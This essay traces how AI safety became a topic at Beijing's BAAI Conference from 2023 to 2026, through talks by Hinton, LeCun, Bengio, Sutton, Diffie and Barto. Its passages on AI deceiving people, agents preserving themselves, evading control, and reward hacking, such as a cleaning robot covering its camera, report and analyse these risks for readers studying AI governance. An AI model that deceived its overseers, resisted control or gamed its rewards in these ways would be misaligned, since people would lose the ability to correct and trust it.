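Much of Hinton's talk, "Two Paths to Intelligence", was about computer hardware. An ordinary computer separates software from hardware, so a trained neural network isn't lost when its machine fails and can run on any other. Hinton had been studying an alternative called mortal computation, in which a network learns to use the physical quirks of its own device. This could take far less energy, but what the network has learned can't simply be copied to another device. Hinton also described a learning method for such hardware, the Forward-Forward algorithm, which had worked on small image datasets.

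Hinton then told the audience that superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he used to think. He said people with bad aims would use it to manipulate voters and win wars. He was most frightened that such systems would become extremely good at deception, because a machine that can deceive people can get them to act for it and so doesn't need a body. "I can't see how to prevent this from happening," he said.

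Hinton thought AI systems might lack the competitive, aggressive goals that evolution gave humans, because people build them. He saw this as one fairly small advantage, but he knew of no case in which something much less intelligent controlled something much more intelligent. That is a good reason to be nervous, as Hinton said he was, but a poor basis for estimating how likely disaster is, because nobody has yet built a system much more intelligent than people and the animal examples are all products of evolution.

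### LeCun's dissent

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had given a very different talk by video in the main programme the day before. He argued that AI was "nowhere near reaching human level intelligence". He said that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old learns to load a dishwasher in minutes, but no machine could do either. He also said that language models had learned only from text, so they had no knowledge of the physical reality behind the words.

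LeCun also offered a mathematical argument, which PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023) reproduces in a rough transcript. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time.

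The arithmetic in LeCun's formula is right, but its assumptions are doubtful, and it was a poor guide to how far language models would get. A wrong step doesn't have to ruin an answer if the model can go back and correct it, as later reasoning models often do.

LeCun's alternative was a system that would use a world model to predict the results of its possible actions and choose those with the lowest "cost". Engineers would hard-wire some of the costs as safety guardrails. LeCun expected such machines to be controllable and to have no desire to dominate the world, though he admitted that nobody had built one.

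LeCun and Russell, often placed in opposing camps, both thought that language models lacked an understanding of the world, and LeCun said there was basically no way to ensure that such a model's output was safe. They disagreed about how hard it would be to specify the right objectives. LeCun treated this as a matter of good design. But a guardrail protects people only if its designers have described the harm correctly and the world model predicts it, and much of alignment research exists because both are difficult.

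Two other speakers discussed how to check what an AI system will do. Joseph Sifakis asked how anyone could validate the properties of systems that nobody can explain. Tegmark was more hopeful, pointing out that a neuroscientist can record only a limited number of brain cells at once, while a researcher can examine every neuron and weight in an artificial network and experiment on them freely. He hoped that this work might eventually produce systems that are guaranteed to be trustworthy.

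### Zhang Hongjiang's position

In October 2023 Zhang Hongjiang signed a joint statement with Yao, Russell, Zeng and others after a meeting at Ditchley Park in England. Tsinghua AIR, the institute whose dean co-convened the meeting, reported that the signatories considered coordinated global action essential to prevent uncontrolled advanced AI from posing unacceptable risks to humanity.

In a discussion published by ChinaTalk, Zhang recalled hearing that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear plant equipment goes into safety. He suggested that the AI field spend 10% or 15% of its own research and development money on safety, since the technology might lead to human extinction. He also wanted every new model to pass a safety certification, and argued that open-source models are easier to check.

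BAAI does not seem to have followed that advice itself. Logogram judges that it has not been a major producer of AI safety research, despite its leaders' views. BAAI's first public work in the area was on ethical principles, and its largest contribution in 2023 was probably the conference.

### Why did it change in 2023?

The release of ChatGPT best explains the timing. OpenAI released it in November 2022. The BAAI conference six months earlier apparently had no forum on loss of control, and the one seven months later gave the subject a day. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia also dates the rise of the discussion in China to after ChatGPT's release. The change reached well beyond BAAI. At the Zhongguancun Forum on 26 May 2023, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called for preventing the loss of control of advanced AI. Concordia AI believes this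 was the first public mention of the subject by the head of a major Chinese technology company.

The foreign guests also helped bring safety onto the programme. Altman had signed a public warning about extinction from AI in May, and Hinton had just left Google and was speaking about the danger. Safety would have come up at any conference that invited the most famous people in AI that summer. But it was the organizers who decided to hold a separate forum, to include the safety of Chinese models and to put Yao, Huang and Zhang Bo on the programme with the visitors. They also gave LeCun the main stage.

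BAAI's ethics work explains less of how AI safety got onto the programme. The principles and the research centre gave the institute some standing and a few foreign contacts, but in four years they led to no known forum on the control of advanced AI.

Chinese scientists' concern about AI safety is harder to assess because it also came first. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Logogram points out that most of the statements it collected were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, which makes it unlikely that they were meant to impress foreigners, though it thinks it plausible that some of the scientists want to be seen among the world's far-sighted technologists. Huang's 2015 article came too early to be a response to the fashion for AI safety in 2023.

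There is little sign that the government ordered the change. China's July 2023 rules on generative AI did not address the loss of control of advanced systems. Officials may still have welcomed the forum, since state media used it to present China as a necessary partner in governing AI.

Most likely, ChatGPT turned AI safety from a private interest of BAAI's leaders into a subject that could draw a large audience, and Concordia's contacts helped them fill the programme. By then there was also more Chinese research to present. At least 13 notable laboratories in China had published preprints on AI safety in the year before October 2023, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. Without Huang and Zhang, BAAI might have held only a panel on the dangers of chatbots.

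## What place has AI safety had at the conference since 2023?

BAAI gave AI safety a full day at the June 2023 conference. The topic has stayed on the programme since then, but there is no sign that any of the three later editions gave it a full day. It has mostly come up in talks and discussions in the opening plenary. BAAI's most concrete contribution to AI safety in this period came at a closed meeting three months before the 2024 conference.

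### The Beijing dialogue of March 2024

On 10 and 11 March 2024, scientists met at the Aman Summer Palace, a Beijing hotel, for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety. Zhang Hongjiang had signed the statement from the first, held in England in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the American research non-profit FAR.AI, hosted the Beijing meeting in partnership with BAAI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Attendees included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao; the governance specialists Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield of Toronto; and Zhang and Huang Tiejun from BAAI.

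The first day ended with a joint statement proposing "red lines" for AI development. The scientists wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, or that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. They also proposed measures to keep developers from crossing these lines. On the second day they presented the proposal privately to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI, which does not name the officials, reports that they "expressed enthusiasm," but this did not commit them to the proposal.

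Conference speakers address a large audience and don't have to agree, so the 2023 programme could include both Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell. The dialogue instead brought together a small invited group to agree on a text and hand it to people in power. It was better suited to influencing policy, but its agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers in general believed, since people who accept such an invitation are probably already worried.

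There is no direct evidence that the dialogue resulted from the 2023 forum, although Yao, Hinton, Zhang and Huang took part in both. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua started the series, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), and neither that account nor FAR.AI's mentions the conference. Contacts from the forum may have helped to make BAAI the partner in Beijing, but that is a guess. There is also no direct evidence that the dialogue shaped the June 2024 conference.

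### Company founders and Huang's levels in 2024

The chief executives of four Chinese large language model start-ups talked about safety at the 2024 conference, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). The head of Baichuan compared AGI's potential to cause human extinction to that of nuclear bombs. Moonshot AI's head raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". The head of ModelBest was more concerned with what happens when companies put models into robots and consumer products.

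Most of the warnings in 2023 came from academics and foreign guests, so hearing them in 2024 from people building the models in China was a real change. But voicing concern did not commit these founders to anything, and only Zhipu's chief executive is on record there as pointing to a written undertaking, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Zhipu had signed at a summit in Seoul the month before. The audience may not have come for safety. 每日经济新闻's *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026) reports that fans surrounded Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, so often after his panel that staff had to help him leave.

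Huang used the same conference to present a timetable for AGI, with a risk attached to each level, and he returned to it in his closing talk in 2026. As Huanqiu reports it, the levels run from 0 to 5:

| Level | What AI can do | Timing | Risk or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thinks less well than people | Past | People misuse or abuse it |
| 1 | Thinks better than people | Happening now | People must choose between giving up effort and "rational trust" |
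| 2 | Surpasses people physically as well | About 2035 | People can no longer physically control it |
| 3 | Becomes conscious by combining perception and thought | | "Rise of the machines" |
| 4 | Becomes aware of itself | | Humans may become a secondary species |
| 5 | Leaves human knowledge and brain design behind | | May explore the universe alone |

It is striking that the chairman of a state-backed institute said this in public. But his scheme has a weakness in that it puts the loss of control at the point where machines get superior bodies, and the worst outcomes after they become conscious. Hinton had argued at BAAI's forum a year earlier that a machine able to deceive people doesn't need a body. By that argument, the danger would begin at level 1, where Huang thinks we already are.

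It is unclear whether BAAI also held a separate safety forum in 2024 or 2025. Neither Concordia AI nor 每日经济新闻 mentions one, but neither was trying to list the whole programme.

### Bengio and Sutton in 2025

The 2025 plenary speakers included Bengio and Richard Sutton, who disagree about whether people should try to control advanced AI at all. They explained their views most fully that year in talks elsewhere, and they probably made similar arguments in Beijing.

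In April, Bengio (2025) warned in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* about agents, AI systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. Such systems might deceive people or act to preserve themselves, and people could lose control of them. He proposed building a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world but has no goals of its own in it. Developers could use it to monitor agents and block dangerous actions. He also wanted regulation.

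Sutton told an audience in Shanghai in September that "fear of AI is exaggerated", and that certain organizations and people who benefit from the fear were stoking it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). According to 新民晚报 (2025), he reasoned that an economy works best when people have different goals and abilities, and that agents with different goals could likewise benefit one another through decentralized cooperation, which he wanted institutions to support. He also predicted that superintelligent AI, or people enhanced by it, would soon far surpass today's humans, that power and resources would flow to the most intelligent agents, and that AI would therefore inevitably replace humans.

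These predictions make Sutton's economic analogy less reassuring. People with different goals trade because each has something the other wants and neither can simply take it. If power shifts to the most intelligent agents, humans may have little to offer and no way to enforce a bargain. The remark about who benefits from fear is about the motives of people who repeat Bengio's warning, which could be right regardless.

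Bengio's plan is difficult in practice because the monitor has to model the world well enough to predict what a very capable agent will do, and developers have to let it block products they want to sell.

The press focused more on robots than on AI safety. 每日经济新闻 called Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, the star of the 2025 conference, where robots fought and danced on the main stage.

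### Diffie and Barto in 2026

The opening plenary covered safety again in 2026, this time through a talk on security engineering by Whitfield Diffie. The talk was called "Security For AI Agents", according to HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026), and Diffie argued for confining agents more strongly. His main argument, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026), was that today's reliance on feedback control, which presumably means watching what a system does and correcting it, works poorly. He preferred formal methods, in which engineers specify mathematically what a program must do, write the program, and then prove that it meets the specification. He expected AI to become the tool that produces the proofs.

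For an AI agent, the hard part is the first step, writing the specification. An engineer can specify which files an agent may open or which computers it may contact, and a proof about such limits would be valuable. But nobody knows how to specify "do no harm" for an agent that is negotiating or giving medical advice. Diffie's method therefore suits his proposal for confinement much better than it suits alignment.

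Liu Sitong of China.org.cn reports a more optimistic Diffie, who told BAAI's security researcher Li Chaozhuo that people and AI would come to understand each other better over time. Both accounts can be accurate, since one can think poorly of current safety engineering and still be hopeful about the long run. They differ more over Diffie's forecast for 2050. Liu reports that he expected machines to do everything and people to be unable to do without them, while 智东西 reports that he expected machine intelligence to surpass people and become the master of the world. No recording or transcript is available to settle the wording, and Barchart carries only BAAI's summary that Diffie discussed "security and trust challenges" of agents.

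Andrew Barto, who helped to found reinforcement learning, a field that depends on rewards, ended his video talk with a warning about designing them badly. 智东西 uses a Chinese term for "perverse instantiation", in which a system achieves its goal in a way its designers never wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. Barto described a specific, well-known fault, and Diffie named a theory he wanted people to use, so it would be an overstatement to report that both laureates said AI safety lacks a theory.

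Speakers were less worried about AI that improves itself. Luo Fuli of Xiaomi said the best models were starting to plan experiments and design measures of success, and that they lagged behind top researchers mainly in asking valuable questions, 每日经济新闻 reports. Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua compared AI making AI to machines making machines in the industrial revolution, but insisted people should remain the outermost driving force. Bo An was the most cautious, though he questioned whether self-improvement would work. He thought weaker systems could not improve in a closed environment and needed feedback from real users.

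Two years earlier, BAAI had been a partner in the meeting that proposed a red line against AI improving itself autonomously. The discussion may be consistent with that red line, since Liu's condition would keep people in charge. But the reported remarks don't explain how anyone would enforce that condition, or at what point an AI's contribution to its successor becomes autonomous.

BAAI also announced results from its own red-team exercise, in which researchers play the attacker. It found that AI agents can help someone find, obtain and synthesize harmful proteins, and it promised a report on the tests. This work addresses catastrophic misuse more directly than anything BAAI had shown at earlier conferences.

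BAAI's press release lists AI safety among the 2026 topics, but Huanqiu's closing report does not name a forum on it. That report covers only about nine of the 25 forums, so there may well have been one on AI safety.

### Has the discussion moved to Shanghai?

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai now has far more political weight than the BAAI Conference. Premier Li Qiang spoke there in 2024 and opened the 2025 conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). President Xi Jinping was the main speaker in 2026. No official above Beijing's mayor or a vice minister is on record at a BAAI opening.

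Shanghai's safety programme has also grown. Concordia AI counted 15 of 107 forums (14%) on safety and governance in 2024, up from 10 of 133 (about 8%) the year before. It had helped run BAAI's 2023 forum, and it hosted its own safety forums in Shanghai in 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 the science ministry was the guiding body for a forum there on science and frontier AI safety. Bengio warned by video that misuse of AI threatened all of humanity, according to *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (龙云 and 王春, 2026). Another speaker, Gao Xinbo of Xidian University, said that adding patches and guardrails to a finished system no longer worked, because an AI that can reason and plan can find the gaps. Diffie had made a similar point to BAAI's audience a month earlier.

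Still, the safety agenda probably did not move from BAAI to Shanghai. Shanghai already had ten such forums in 2023, the year of BAAI's major safety day, and BAAI kept inviting speakers on safety afterwards. Shanghai gained much more, but safety's share of the BAAI programme can't be measured without complete forum lists. Beijing has no obvious substitute for the BAAI Conference. The state-backed Zhongguancun Forum had no safety or governance session among its six AI forums in 2023 or its seven in 2024.

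### Did the conference influence research or policy?

The case for influence rests mainly on timing and people. Concordia AI counted about seven papers a month on the safety of advanced AI from Chinese institutions in 2023, and 18 a month in 2024. The number of research groups with a sustained interest in the subject rose from 11 to 24 between May and December 2024. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", four months after the scientists had presented their red lines to officials in Beijing. That September a national standards committee published a framework that covered loss of control. In December, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments. They included Zhipu, whose chief executive had spoken at BAAI in June, and 01.AI, whose founder had met the scientists in March.

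Each of these has a more likely explanation. Concordia AI says the rise in research followed ChatGPT, and the monthly rate was steady through 2024, with no reported jump after the June conference. Premier Li had already called human control over AI a red line at Davos in January 2024, two months before the Beijing dialogue, so officials did not need to get the idea from the scientists. Zhipu made its first commitments in Seoul before its chief executive appeared at BAAI. The meeting with officials was also part of the dialogue, which was a separate BAAI activity from the conference.

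Interest in safety also rose at meetings BAAI does not run. The World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, another state-backed event, had no safety or governance forums in 2023 and two in 2024. At its November 2026 edition, engineers from DeepSeek and Alibaba discussed the dangers of releasing open models, according to 光明网's *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”* (2026). Alibaba's Liu Dayiheng pointed out that a company can't recall an open model once it has spread, and that other developers may get around its safeguards. This is a serious objection to Zhang Hongjiang's view that open models are safer because they are easier to check, and it also applies to BAAI's own open models.

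When asked in 2026 why the conference's main attractions kept changing, from large models to robots to world models, BAAI's head, Wang Zhongyuan, told 每日经济新闻 that the conference was more like a platform that reflected the changing times. He was talking about the industry's interests in general, but his description also fits safety. The conference probably introduced some Chinese students and engineers to alignment. Evidence of a larger influence would be researchers who say they changed direction after a talk, or a policy document that draws on one, but neither has come to light.
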